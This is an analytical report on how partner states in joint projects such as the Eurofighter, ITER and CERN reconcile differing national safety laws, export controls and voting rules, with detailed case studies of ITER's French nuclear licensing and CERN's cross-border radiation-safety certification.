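# How multinational technology projects reconcile different national safety and ethics rules

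## What partner states must reconcile and the legal means they use

In a multinational technology project, several states pay for, build or run one piece of technology together, such as a laboratory, a space station or a combat aircraft. In this report, "partner states" means the participants, including bodies such as Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) where they have a say in the project's decisions. Each partner state has its own safety laws, moral limits on research and export controls. These rarely match, so the partners have to settle whose rules apply to which part of the work and who may refuse.

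Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter Typhoon jet together, so Britain needed German approval to sell 48 of them to Saudi Arabia, as DW's *Germany makes U-turn on weapons deliveries to Saudi Arabia* (2024) explained. Germany had restricted arms exports to the kingdom since 2018 over the war in Yemen and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and it did not agree to the sale until January 2024. Germany has a large share of the work on the Typhoon, but a small share can be enough for a state to claim a veto. In DW's *Germany rebuffs UK over Saudi arms exports* (2019), Tom Enders, then head of Airbus, complained that "even just a tiny German part" in a helicopter led Germany to claim the right to block a French sale.

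### Four kinds of disagreement

The Saudi dispute was about a customer. Partner states also disagree about how safe a technology must be, what work is morally permissible, and who is responsible for harm. One dispute can raise several of these questions, as when Germany objected to the customer on moral grounds, but the questions need different remedies.

Safety disagreements are often about proof as much as about the level of protection. Two regulators can both want to shield workers from radiation and still ask for different evidence that the shielding works. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, straddles the border between France and Switzerland. Ghislain Roy (2007), then in the safety unit of CERN's accelerator department, described the Swiss as "usually more pragmatic and less doctrinal" than the French. One clumsy solution to such differences is to build to the stricter standard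 and pay the extra cost. This fails only where two rules conflict outright, for example when one country's fire code requires a door to open in an emergency and another's security code requires the same door to lock. The partners can also seek a finding of equivalence, in which a regulator accepts that different rules protect people as well as its own would.

A stricter standard does not resolve the disagreement when a partner state thinks the work itself is wrong. Some European Union members support research on human embryonic stem cells and others restrict or forbid it, yet all pay into the common research budget. A government that objects to destroying embryos will still object if the laboratory is careful, but it can ask that the work be done elsewhere or without its money. Whether that is enough is a further moral question, since some people believe that paying into a shared fund already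 makes them complicit.

In disputes over recipients, a state may accept its partners having the technology and object only to their passing it on. Physical goods are easier to control than knowledge because customs officers can stop them at the border. In the UK government's *Open General Export Licence* (2026) for the Typhoon, "goods" include software and technology and "export" includes electronic transfer, so an engineer who emails a controlled drawing abroad needs permission, just as a firm shipping an engine does.

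Partner states must settle who compensates whom for harm and who ends up with the site. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has rules for both in its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). Under Article 15, the organisation compensates for damage to the extent that the relevant law makes it liable, and its members are not liable merely because they belong. If the compensation exceeds the insurance and the annual operating budget, the members consult. Raising the overall budget takes a unanimous decision, so a very large claim would depend on every member agreeing to pay. After the experiments end, France takes over the facilities and a fund for dismantling them, and the organisation then has no further responsibility unless the two have agreed otherwise.

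### Treaties, memoranda, immunities and licences

A founding treaty is the agreement between states that sets up a project. Euratom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed ITER's in Paris on 21 November 2006. It created an intergovernmental organisation with its own legal personality, which can sign contracts, own property, obtain licences and go to court. The 1998 agreement among fifteen states on the International Space Station, which John Gantt analysed in *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* (2002), created no separate body. Each partner develops and funds its own parts of the station, while the United States leads the overall management. The choice matters for safety because a regulator can deal with a single organisation if there is one, but otherwise each partner has to answer for its own part.

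When a joint facility is on one state's territory, the organisation usually also signs a host state agreement, which governs its dealings with that state's authorities. The ITER Agreement requires one with France. In July 2000, CERN and France signed a narrower agreement on the safety of installations linked to two of CERN's large accelerators.

A memorandum of understanding sets out working details between governments or agencies, and its legal force varies. For the space station, NASA signed separate memoranda with the Canadian, European and Russian space agencies and with the Japanese government. Gantt concludes that these are not treaties in the strict sense, since they are not agreements between states, but that they are binding under international law, which is consistent with NASA's own procedures. The memorandum that Britain and Turkey signed in July 2025 for a Typhoon sale was a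 much weaker commitment. Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025) called it a preliminary agreement, and Turkey's defence ministry spoke of "a mutual ambition" to conclude the necessary arrangements.

Intergovernmental organisations usually enjoy immunity, which means that national courts cannot try them or seize their property unless someone with the authority to waive it does so. Immunity is meant to prevent any one member, above all the host state, from running the organisation through its own judges. It does not in itself exempt an organisation from national law, and CERN and ITER differ sharply on whether such law applies to them. Roy told a 2007 audience that national laws "are not applicable" to CERN, which has its own safety rules modelled on European directives or national laws, and that such an organisation should never give up its rights by,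 for example, submitting to a national licensing scheme. CERN, France and Switzerland were still discussing a three-way agreement at the time. By contrast, Article 14 of ITER's founding agreement requires the organisation to observe French law on nuclear safety, licensing and environmental protection, and under Article 12 its immunities do not reduce that duty.

One project may need several of these texts, and not every partner has to join each one. A decision on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, lists three for ITER: the founding agreement, an arrangement for applying it provisionally, and a separate agreement on privileges and immunities. A European Commission paper on the negotiations names representatives from six of the seven partners, all except the United States, as having adopted the final report on the immunities agreement.

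An export licence is a government's permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Re-export consent is the further permission that a buyer needs from the supplier state before passing them to a third country. Under the UK government's Typhoon licence, dated 11 March 2026, British firms may send parts, but not complete aircraft, to fifteen countries for production, development or maintenance, and to Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Turkey for maintenance only. The licence does not cover goods intended for re-export outside the listed countries and purposes. The minister can change or withdraw it at any time, which is a problem for a buyer who will need spare parts for decades. RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024) suggests that Saudi Arabia had come to worry about this because of German reluctance.

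### How partners vote

The voting rule in a project's governing council determines how much one partner's objection counts. Under majority vote, a proposal passes if more partners vote for it than against. Weighted voting gives some partners more votes than others, usually in line with what they pay. Consensus requires that no partner formally objects, while strict unanimity requires every partner to vote in favour. Both rules give every partner a veto, which is the power to block a proposal alone. A treaty can also give a veto to a particular partner, such as the host state, while the rest decide by majority.

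Suppose five states share a test reactor. State A pays 50 per cent of the costs, B and C 15 per cent each, and D and E 10 per cent each. The reactor is in B. The director proposes to run it at higher power.

| Rule | A objects, E abstains, the rest are in favour | A and E abstain, the rest are in favour | B objects, the rest are in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Passes, 3 to 1 | Passes, 3 to 0 | Passes, 4 to 1 |
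| Vote weighted by payment | Fails, 40 to 50 | Passes, 40 to 0 | Passes, 85 to 15 |
| Consensus | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Majority vote, with a veto for the host state | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Some councils ignore abstentions when they test for unanimity, which makes unanimity close to consensus. The middle column matters in practice because a government can often stay silent on a decision when it could not defend voting for it at home.

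Real projects combine different decision rules. Under Article 6 of the ITER Agreement, the council that runs ITER must be unanimous to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit new members. On most other matters, the members must try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by contributions. Decisions on safety and licensing also need the agreement of the "Host Party", which is Euratom, not France. The council cannot change which member supplies which components unless the members concerned consent.

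National export law is separate from these arrangements. AFP's *Germany approves Eurofighter jet delivery to Turkey* (2025) reported that every member of the consortium must approve a Typhoon sale, but even unanimous approval does not supply an export licence. ITER's founders deliberately preserved this separation. Under Article 20, no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its national export controls, so a national licensing office could still block the export of a component that the council had unanimously approved.

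### Why national law survives a treaty

Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main statement of the rules on treaties, makes every treaty in force binding on its parties. Article 27 bars a state from using its own law as an excuse for not performing. States owe these duties to one another, however, and Article 27 does not repeal national statutes. A judge or an inspector may therefore have to keep applying a conflicting statute even while the state is in breach of the treaty.

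Countries differ in how a treaty becomes part of their national law. Under some constitutions, a ratified treaty becomes national law directly. In a dualist system, it stays outside national law until the state incorporates it, typically by passing a statute. Gantt describes the United States as dualist in some respects, because its courts can apply certain agreements directly but others first need legislation from Congress. For example, the earlier space station agreement, from 1988, contained a promise to keep patent applications secret, and Congress had to pass legislation to make American law match it.

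Parliaments also control whether a treaty takes effect. The ITER agreement could not enter into force until all seven signatories had ratified, accepted or approved it under their own procedures. The space station agreement, signed in January 1998, took effect for Canada, Japan, Russia and the United States in March 2001. In October 2002 it still did not bind the European states, because the European Space Agency was waiting for its three largest signatories to ratify it and France had not finished doing so. Work continued under an interim arrangement that any party could leave with 120 days' notice.

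A legislature can stop a project by refusing to fund it, without voting to withdraw. Under the space station agreement, each partner's financial obligations depend on its legislature approving the funds, and the government promises only its best efforts to obtain them. On Gantt's reading, if the American president requests the money and Congress refuses, the United States is excused to the extent of the shortfall.

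A regulator's power is narrower but can be just as final. ITER's director-general must obtain permits to build and run the reactor, and a French refusal would stop the project whatever the seven partners had agreed. Germany's federal security council decides on the country's arms exports. Reuters' *Germany OKs Eurofighter delivery to Turkey, Spiegel reports* (2025) noted that the council meets behind closed doors. The other Typhoon partners can lobby its members beforehand but cannot attend to answer objections.

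### The cases and what they leave out

Six cases together cover the four disagreements, and each has public treaty texts or rules that can be compared with what the partners later did. ITER and CERN handle the safety question in contrasting ways, and the space station uses a third approach, in which each partner controls its own modules. Who may receive what is the main issue for the Eurofighter and its intended successors, GCAP (Britain, Italy and Japan) and FCAS (France, Germany and Spain), and also for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. The case centred on moral disagreement is European Union funding of embryonic stem cell research.

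One of these projects, FCAS, partly broke up in June 2026 when France and Germany abandoned its joint fighter. AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* (2026) attributes this to quarrels between the companies, so it is weak evidence of how conflicting safety or ethics rules affect a project.

One failed project does not correct the main bias in a set of cases like this. Projects that survive leave treaties, licences and parliamentary answers, but a project that four governments discussed for a year and then dropped may leave almost no record. If export vetoes do most of their damage by deterring partners before they sign, then looking only at signed projects will understate that damage. There are hints of such damage. Enders warned in DW's 2019 report that Airbus might have to develop "German-free products", and by 2024, according to DW, the defence industry was saying that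 possible partners in tank and aircraft projects feared German restrictions. Both warnings come from people with a commercial interest, and there is no way to count projects that were never proposed.

The same problem affects any feature that the surviving projects share. ITER and the Typhoon both have national control over exports, but this doesn't show that such control helps hold projects together, because it may have been just as common in projects that never got that far.

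## ITER under French nuclear safety law

ITER is an experimental machine under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France to test whether nuclear fusion can serve as an energy source. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel chamber in which magnets hold a plasma (a very hot gas of charged particles) away from the walls. Deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, fuse there into helium and release neutrons. The target is 500 megawatts of fusion power for more than six minutes, ten times the power used to heat the plasma. The seven members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and the European Union, which takes part through Euratom. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six about 9.1 per cent each,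 mostly by delivering finished parts.

Tritium is radioactive, and the neutrons released by fusion make the surrounding steel radioactive too. ITER therefore has to contain radioactive gas and dust, shield its workers and dispose of nuclear waste, and some state's rules have to set the standards for doing so.

### The treaty clause that brings in French law

ITER's members adopted the host state's safety rules, although they could have written their own, as CERN has done under a different arrangement with the same French regulator. Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, in the text that the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated in April 2007, obliges the ITER Organization to observe "applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State" in a fixed list of fields: the health and safety of workers and the public, the safety of the nuclear installation, radiation protection, nuclear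 materials, licensing, the environment, and security against malicious acts. Purchasing and intellectual property are not on the list, and the Agreement has separate provisions for both.

As the first section described, the organisation's immunities leave this duty intact. So does Article 7, which bars the director-general and staff from taking instructions from any government, because the ban applies "without prejudice to Article 14". Without that exception, a director-general who stopped work on a French inspector's instructions might have been accused of serving one member state. Article 7 also makes the director-general responsible for safety.

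The organisation must obey French law, but this duty alone does not give French officials the right to enter the site, which is inviolable. The organisation also keeps its immunity from French courts. As the ITER Organization explains in its guide to these texts, France and the organisation can sign extra protocols on inspections, and the French parliament approved one for labour inspections in April 2010. The nuclear regulator has a stronger means of enforcement, because it can withhold approval for the next stage of the work without going to court.

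Euratom signed the ITER Agreement for Europe, so France is not a party to it. The organisation and the French government therefore signed a Headquarters Agreement on 7 November 2007, which took effect on 9 April 2008 and brought the immunities into French law. Euratom, rather than France, also holds the host's veto in the Council, ITER's governing body, over decisions touching Article 14, so the other six members cannot outvote Europe on safety.

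### Licensing in stages

Under French law, whether a site is a "basic nuclear installation" depends partly on how much radioactive material it holds. *Regulatory framework for ITER* (Elbez-Uzan, 2020), written by ITER's then head of licensing, gives the threshold for tritium as about 27 grams. It also states that JET, a fusion machine in Britain, would have counted as a basic nuclear installation if it had been in France. The ITER members' choice of site therefore also determined how strictly the law would treat their machine.

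ITER prepared its first safety file in 2008. The regulator, known as ASN until it became ASNR in 2025, rejected it and asked for improvements. The second file, submitted in March 2010, ran to nearly 6,000 pages, according to *French Regulators Give ITER Go-Ahead* (2012). It included a preliminary safety report and a study of the effects on the surroundings. ASN, the environmental authorities and independent experts examined it, and the public could comment in an inquiry from 15 June to 4 August 2011. The inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion that September. The decree authorising ITER's creation is dated 9 November 2012.

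The decree let ITER build the installation but not operate it. In November 2013, ASN set 70 technical requirements, on top of 25 demands it had made during licensing and 162 commitments ITER had given. Some of the requirements are hold points, stages of construction that ITER may not begin until ASN has accepted its evidence. In July 2014, for example, ASN allowed ITER to pour the concrete slab that carries the machine. ITER needs further approvals before the first radioactive material enters the installation, and a full reassessment follows every ten years. Dismantling will need a separate decree.

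This sequence works only if an operator can demonstrate safety in advance, which is difficult for a machine built to find out how such a plasma behaves. In 2024, ITER proposed to make its safety case in phases. It would run on ordinary hydrogen and then deuterium, starting in 2034, and move to deuterium and tritium in 2039, using data from each phase to support the safety case for the next. ASN found this suitable for an exploratory project and compatible with the decree, but warned of an "industrial risk". If the results of one phase did not allow ITER to prove that the next is safe, the members would have paid for a machine that they could not run as planned.

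### Parts made by members

French law makes the nuclear operator, in this case the ITER Organization, responsible for the safety of its installation. However, the members' domestic agencies buy most of the machine. Each agency is a separate legal body with its own staff and budget, which signs contracts with manufacturers and delivers the components. The ITER Organization therefore answers to the regulator for a bad weld even though a member chose and paid the supplier.

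French requirements reach suppliers through a chain of agreements. ITER identifies the parts that matter for safety, which French law calls "important for protection", and defines what each must be able to do. It then signs a procurement agreement with the domestic agency, which passes the requirements to its contractors, and they pass them to their subcontractors. ITER, not a supplier such as a forge in India, answers to the French regulator, so it has to supervise every level of subcontracting directly, with more attention to the parts on which safety depends most.

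The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, has a particularly long chain of suppliers. *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency, made its last section with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto. In June 2025, ITER's own safety inspectors visited Mangiarotti, an Italian company in the consortium that builds these sections. They checked whether the requirements had reached the workshop, how the company recorded and handled faults, whether staff were qualified, and how it guarded against fraudulent parts. Later that year, they inspected suppliers in the United States and India. ITER also audited the quality systems of all seven domestic agencies that year.

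The French regulator can also inspect ITER's supply chain. Elbez-Uzan mentioned a memorandum of understanding that provides for three to fifteen inspections a year, including visits to domestic agencies and to manufacturers anywhere in the world. All five inspections in 2025 took place at the ITER site, though two dealt with how ITER supervises its contractors. In December, the inspectors examined a case of suspected fraud that ITER had found in the manufacture of supports important for protection. ITER's discovery of the case is some evidence that its checks work, but ASNR was not satisfied with them overall. It concluded that ITER had still not finished reorganising its supervision and needed to keep better records of safety-related work.

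ITER can reject a faulty part, but it cannot simply give the work to another member, because the Council may change who supplies what only with the consent of the members concerned. Better records would not fix this more basic weakness. A commercial operator would have more freedom to replace a poor supplier.

### The refusal of January 2022

The vacuum vessel consists of nine sectors, which ITER has to weld together inside the building. Joining the first two is very hard to undo, so ASN had made the start of assembly a hold point. On 1 February 2021, ITER asked ASN to release the hold point, and ASN had a year to examine the request. ASN refused in a letter to the director-general on 25 January 2022 (ASN, 2022).

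The letter gave seven reasons, most of them about radiation or weight. ITER expected more neutrons over the machine's life than the design allowed for. Its maps of radiation levels did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not correctly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time. ITER had not finished designing the shielding and had reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

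Any of these problems might require heavier equipment or more shielding, which would increase the load on the concrete slab. When ASN allowed ITER to pour the slab in 2014, it asked for proof, before installation began, that the equipment would not overload the slab. In 2022, ITER's calculations still left out recent design changes, the slab's separation from some of its earthquake bearings, an extreme earthquake, and certain combinations of heat and pressure. ASN recognised that protecting workers could conflict with limiting the load on the building, since shielding adds weight.

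The seventh reason was that the first two sectors to arrive were not quite the right shape, so ASN could not be sure that the planned methods of welding and checking the joints would work. It urged ITER not to do anything to the sectors that would be difficult to reverse.

ITER replied publicly a month later in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022), which described hold points as customary when building a nuclear site and the letter as a request for "some further clarifications". Perrier, who headed ITER's safety and quality department, promised key answers in the second quarter of 2022 and said that the refusal had not yet affected the assembly schedule. The phrase "some further clarifications" understated ASN's request for a thorough design review, preferably with outside contributions, followed by a complete new file on the finished design.

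ITER lowered the first sector into the assembly pit in May 2022 despite the hold point, which it interpreted as covering the welding of sectors but not their placement. By the end of the year, it had announced a further delay, which ASN linked to manufacturing defects in the sectors and corrosion in the thermal shields that insulate the magnets. ASN also criticised a "lack of safety culture" in ITER's handling of some of the defects.

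The refusal itself probably caused little delay. ITER had to repair the edges of the sectors anyway, because the errors could have prevented its automated welding tools from working properly. The repairs would have been harder if it had welded the first two sectors in 2022. The earlier schedule planned first plasma for 2025, and the current one plans to start research in 2034. The pandemic, the repairs and a redesign of the inner wall all contributed to that gap. ASN's objections may have contributed as well, since the new plan takes account of ITER's difficulty in proving the machine safe for its whole life at once, and some of the 2022 objections involved that difficulty.

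The welding, a job for twelve robots, had still not begun in July 2026, more than four years after the refusal (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*). ITER sent the first files for a new request in 2025, and ASNR's *Les installations nucléaires de recherche et industrielles diverses* (2026) noted that ITER had become more open about the safety issues. Meanwhile, ITER kept placing sectors in the pit. By late November 2026, seven of the nine modules, each a sector with its magnets and thermal shield, were in place, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Placing them before ASNR has approved the welding saves time if the approval comes, but if ASNR asked for changes to the sectors, ITER might have to lift modules of well over a thousand tonnes out again.

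### The vacuum vessel and the pressure rules

France originally classed ITER's vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment. That category suits fission power reactors, where water under high pressure is the main load on the steel. ITER's vessel also holds pressurized water, at 11 bar, inside its double wall, but its designers were more concerned with the electromagnetic forces on the walls when the plasma becomes unstable and moves.

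French law already had an exemption for certain equipment in which pressure is not a significant design factor. ITER applied for it in March 2025, and ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) granted it on 14 April 2026, after a two-week public consultation. The vessel then no longer counted as nuclear pressure equipment.

The technical case was less clear-cut than the public statements suggested. ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) called the pressure loads "comparatively minor", and Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) called them negligible. ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) contains its experts' earlier review of the figures. ITER had first compared the deformation from a rare and severe plasma event with the deformation from water at the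 design pressure of 18 bar, and obtained a ratio of 4.43. The experts objected that, under ITER's own guide, the comparison should use normal conditions. With a milder event, the ratio fell to 2.7. The experts also asked for a comparison of stresses, which gave minimum ratios of about 2 where the vessel's shape is irregular and 2.5 elsewhere.

Electromagnetic forces are therefore the larger load, but pressure forces half as large are not negligible. The experts also pointed out that the pressure rules could cover the vessel if their purpose is to prevent it from bursting under any imposed force. ASNR's decision nevertheless described the pressure forces as small beside the electromagnetic ones. Its judgement about which rules fit was defensible, but the relative size of the forces was not enough to decide the question.

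ASNR replaced the pressure rules with conditions written for this vessel. Within twelve months, ITER must list the safety requirements for each part of the vessel, based on recognised codes or standards. An accredited third party must check manufacturing, installation and repairs. ITER must also set a limit on flaws in the welds between sectors that is strict enough to prevent a sudden fracture. At least a year before the first experiments, it must submit a plan for monitoring the vessel in use. The vessel remains important for protection because it is the first barrier around the radioactive material.

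ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said the change was very important for "the timely progress" of the project and mentioned guidelines on the largest acceptable flaw. The applicant therefore expected the change to save time. This makes the new limit on weld flaws the best test of whether the exemption has lowered protection, though the expected time saving does not prove that the old rules were safer.

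### One authority, with rules made for other machines

In 2022, the French nuclear regulator blocked welding that mattered to all seven members, and ITER began supplying more evidence. Because ITER had adopted the host state's law, the members did not have to negotiate over what counted as safe, and no member could trade its consent to the welding for a concession elsewhere. With seven national regulators, ITER might have had to satisfy seven different requests for proof, or the members might have argued for years over which request to accept.

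From the early phases of the project until 2026, ITER's vessel was subject to pressure rules modelled on another kind of reactor. By then manufacturers had built most of the sectors, so the relief will mainly help with the welding and later work. ITER caused some of the delay by not filing its formal request until 2025, but it was also building a type of machine that no nuclear regulator had licensed before. Elbez-Uzan had warned in 2020 that codes written for fission plants did not fully suit fusion, and that regulators would need new skills to assess hazards such as plasma events and dust explosions.

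The 2022 refusal concerned an overloaded slab, an underestimated radiation dose and a badly shaped joint, which would worry a regulator at any large nuclear site, whether it used fission or fusion. Rules written specifically for fusion might have spared ITER the pressure classification, but the project would still have had to deal with those objections.

French practice was also more flexible than a detailed rulebook would have been. Elbez-Uzan described it as a limited set of fixed requirements with wide scope for the operator to demonstrate safety in its own way. This flexibility allowed ASN to accept a safety case in phases and ASNR to replace one set of rules with another without new legislation. A host state whose law prescribed each technical detail would have been a worse choice for an experiment, even with equally strict standards.

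The six members outside Europe accepted a large disadvantage in having no vote on French law, which can change during the Agreement's initial 35-year term. They are protected because Article 14 refers to the "applicable" national law, so ITER falls under the general rules for French nuclear sites. Other states regulate fusion differently. Nuclear News noted that Britain treats fusion machines like other uses of radioactive materials outside the nuclear sector, which a British official defended as proportionate to the hazard. Under that approach, the question of pressure equipment for fission reactors might never have arisen in the same form.

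### Peaceful use and Russia's membership

French law covers only the fields that Article 14 lists. Article 20 governs how the technology is used. The members and the organisation may use anything they generate or receive under the Agreement only for peaceful purposes, and they may not pass it to a third party for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful use. The restriction does not cover technology that a member developed independently. France will remain bound by Article 20 after it takes over the site for dismantling.

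No authority has the power over peaceful use that ASNR has over safety. The Council sets a policy by unanimous vote, and the members agree to consult one another on problems. The Council's chair can mediate disputes, but arbitration requires the parties' consent. A member accused of military use could therefore block a stricter policy and decline arbitration. Article 10 commits the members to sharing the project's results as widely as is appropriate, and in 2025 ITER was giving private fusion companies access to its simulation programs.

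Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained this arrangement, but Russia stayed. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Russia still had a role in ITER despite European Union sanctions. The Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and adding one would require an amendment ratified by every party, including Russia. Any member except Euratom has been able to leave since October 2017, ten years after the Agreement took effect, but it would still owe its contribution to the construction. Because this clause excludes Euratom, the European Union cannot use it to withdraw.

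Russia also keeps its vote. Appointing a director-general requires unanimity, so Russia could have blocked Barabaschi, who took office after the invasion began. The other members also have a practical reason to keep Russia in the project, because its domestic agency supplies upper ports for the vacuum vessel, parts for the magnets' power supply and other components. The Council cannot reassign that work without Russia's consent.

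The other members' export controls still apply to what they send, and Russian parts must meet French safety requirements. In July 2025, ITER's safety inspectors examined the Russian agency and its supplier NIIEFA remotely, but carried out their other foreign inspections that year on site. ITER's quality auditors also dealt remotely with the European and Indian agencies in 2025. Inspectors working remotely depend more on what the supplier chooses to show them.

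## CERN's own safety rules and its two host states

Unlike ITER, CERN writes its own safety rules and does not need an operating licence from the French regulator. Instead, that regulator and its Swiss counterpart judge whether CERN's rules protect people as well as their national rules would.

CERN needs safety rules because its machines produce radiation. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), accelerates protons in a 27-kilometre ring under France and Switzerland and makes them collide. Stray particles leave some of the surrounding equipment radioactive, so CERN has to shield its workers, monitor what escapes into the air and water, and dispose of radioactive waste.

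### One machine under two sets of rules

Until 2011, different safety rules applied on the French and Swiss sides of CERN. France had a 1972 convention with CERN on radiation protection and another, from 2000, on the safety of the LHC and the older accelerator that feeds it. Switzerland had a 1993 agreement on radiation protection. CERN's *Radiation protection and radiation safety* acknowledged that "a different framework applied to the same activities" in the two countries. If technicians took a magnet out of the tunnel in France and repaired it in a Swiss workshop, different rules applied to it once it crossed the border.

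CERN spent about 18 months negotiating a replacement with ASN, the French regulator, and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health. CERN (2010), the paper that presented the draft to CERN's governing council, argued that the facilities are technically a single entity and need a single set of rules. By then the Swiss government, the French foreign ministry and the European Commission had accepted the draft. The three parties signed it on 15 November 2010, and the final text, the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), took effect on 16 September 2011.

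The agreement let CERN avoid the national licensing that Roy had warned against, and it gave the regulators a formal role over the whole site, including future installations. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) stressed that the two host states had a common legal basis for overseeing CERN for the first time.

### How certification works

CERN must write rules that cover each facility from design to dismantling. It submits them, and any substantial changes, to the two authorities for "certification", the agreement's term for a written finding of equivalence.

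The test compares levels of protection, so CERN's rules can differ from those of its host states. Suppose one state would require thicker shielding around a workshop and the other would require shorter shifts inside it. CERN could instead put a robot in the workshop, provided both authorities accepted that workers would be as well protected. This approach avoids the extra cost of meeting both states' rules, and it also works where those rules conflict.

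When the authorities certify a rule, they must also take account of CERN's operating requirements and "the protection of its interests". This makes sense because ordinary rules may not suit such an unusual machine. But it also gives CERN an argument for leniency, and the agreement doesn't limit how much weight the authorities may give that argument.

The agreement also does not say what happens if one authority certifies a rule and the other refuses. The most natural reading is that both must agree, which would give each host state a veto over CERN's radiation rules, a power no other member state has.

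For a new facility, CERN provides an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, then a full safety file and the operating rules before it switches the facility on. This sequence resembles ITER's licensing but has no hold points. CERN has to "respond" to the authorities' observations and requests, a weaker duty than complying with them, and no article expressly forbids it to start a machine while a question remains open.

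The three parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call a meeting. The authorities use these meetings to tell CERN about changes in national law, so CERN may have to revise a rule they have already certified. They also approve CERN's methods for estimating radiation doses and accredit the service that measures its workers' exposure.

CERN's *Ionising Radiation* describes how CERN developed its own way of classifying radioactive material for transport, which satisfies the European road rules on both sides of the border. It also describes a quick method, approved by the host states, for clearing components that are very unlikely to have become radioactive. In April 2023, the host states endorsed CERN's models for estimating the public's radiation exposure.

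According to those models, nobody living near CERN received more than 0.01 millisieverts in 2024, against a legal limit of 1 and a natural background of about 3. The French and Swiss authorities also run their own monitors on and around the site, so they need not rely entirely on CERN's measurements. The low doses are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that certification works, because doses may have been just as low under the old agreements.

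### Visits, accidents and waste

The two authorities plan their site visits together and agree on the dates and topics with CERN in advance. They can add visits if needed. Their two joint visits in 2025 covered emergency management and the systems that control access to areas with a radiation risk. ASNR, ASN's successor, reported that the practices were satisfactory. An announced visit on an agreed topic is more likely to reveal a badly designed procedure than to reveal that staff usually ignore a good one.

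CERN must immediately report any significant event to both the French and Swiss authorities. It rates the event on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which nuclear regulators around the world use, so the two authorities do not have to reconcile different national definitions of a serious accident.

CERN moves radioactive material within its site as it sees fit and on its own responsibility. On public roads, it follows the European rules on dangerous goods, with special exemptions, and the French and Swiss authorities recognise each other's exemptions. Imports and exports of radioactive material still need national permits, but each authority takes the other's permits into account.

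Waste is harder to share, since neither country wants to dispose of the other's. Article 7 requires a fair distribution between the two, measured by quantity, radioactivity and toxicity. It also requires CERN to use the disposal routes with the greatest technical and economic advantages. These aims can conflict if the best route for most items is in the same country. The agreement sets no ratio, and the parties approve each route at their meetings. The country where a component became radioactive no longer determines where it is disposed of.

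Article 10 preserves each host state's stronger power to take measures in the interest of its own security, including requesting that CERN suspend the operation of its facilities. This power comes from CERN's older agreements with each state, and certification does not remove it. Although this would be a request rather than an order, CERN would find it hard to refuse a state on which it depends for roads, emergency services and its staff's residence permits.

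If the parties disagree about what the agreement means, they first try to settle the matter amicably. The president of the CERN Council can then mediate or bring in the whole Council. If that fails, the dispute goes to a single arbitrator under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Unlike ITER's members, the parties have accepted arbitration in advance. Any party can end the agreement with three years' notice, which leaves time to negotiate a replacement.

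### Why most members have no veto

France and Switzerland each had to sign the tripartite agreement, so either could have blocked it. The other member states could only vote on it in the Council, where it needed a two-thirds majority of all members. A state with stricter radiation rules at home could therefore have lost the vote, even though its scientists work at CERN.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote. Contributions depend on national income, but the largest contributor has no more votes than the smallest. The majority required depends on the decision:

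| Decision | Support needed | Can one member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | Simple majority of those voting | No |
| Budget | Two-thirds of those voting | No |
| New research programme, choice of director-general, cooperation with outside bodies | Two-thirds of all members | No |
| Changing a spending limit already set for a programme's initial period | Two-thirds of all members, with no participant voting against | Yes, if it takes part in the programme |
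| Admitting a new member | All members | Yes |
| Amending the Convention | Written acceptance by all members | Yes |

The vetoes protect members against unexpected costs, unwanted new members and changes to the founding agreement, but do not cover how CERN runs its machines. When a decision needs two-thirds of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This later determined whether CERN kept a Russian partner.

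A member that loses a vote can still decline to join a research programme and pay nothing towards it, as long as it takes part in at least one programme that the Council has classed as basic. It can also leave CERN at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. Opting out lets a government avoid paying for work it objects to, but would not protect its country from radiation released in an accident.

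### No military work and no secret results

Article II of the Convention says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

CERN's rules against doing military research and keeping results secret spare its members several negotiations. If CERN did military research, its members would have to agree on which weapons it could work on and which members could see the results. Switzerland, which is neutral, might not have agreed to host it. If CERN kept its results secret, each government would want a say in who else received them, as the Typhoon partners do over exports of the aircraft. Because CERN publishes its results, no member can insist that others get its consent before passing them on.

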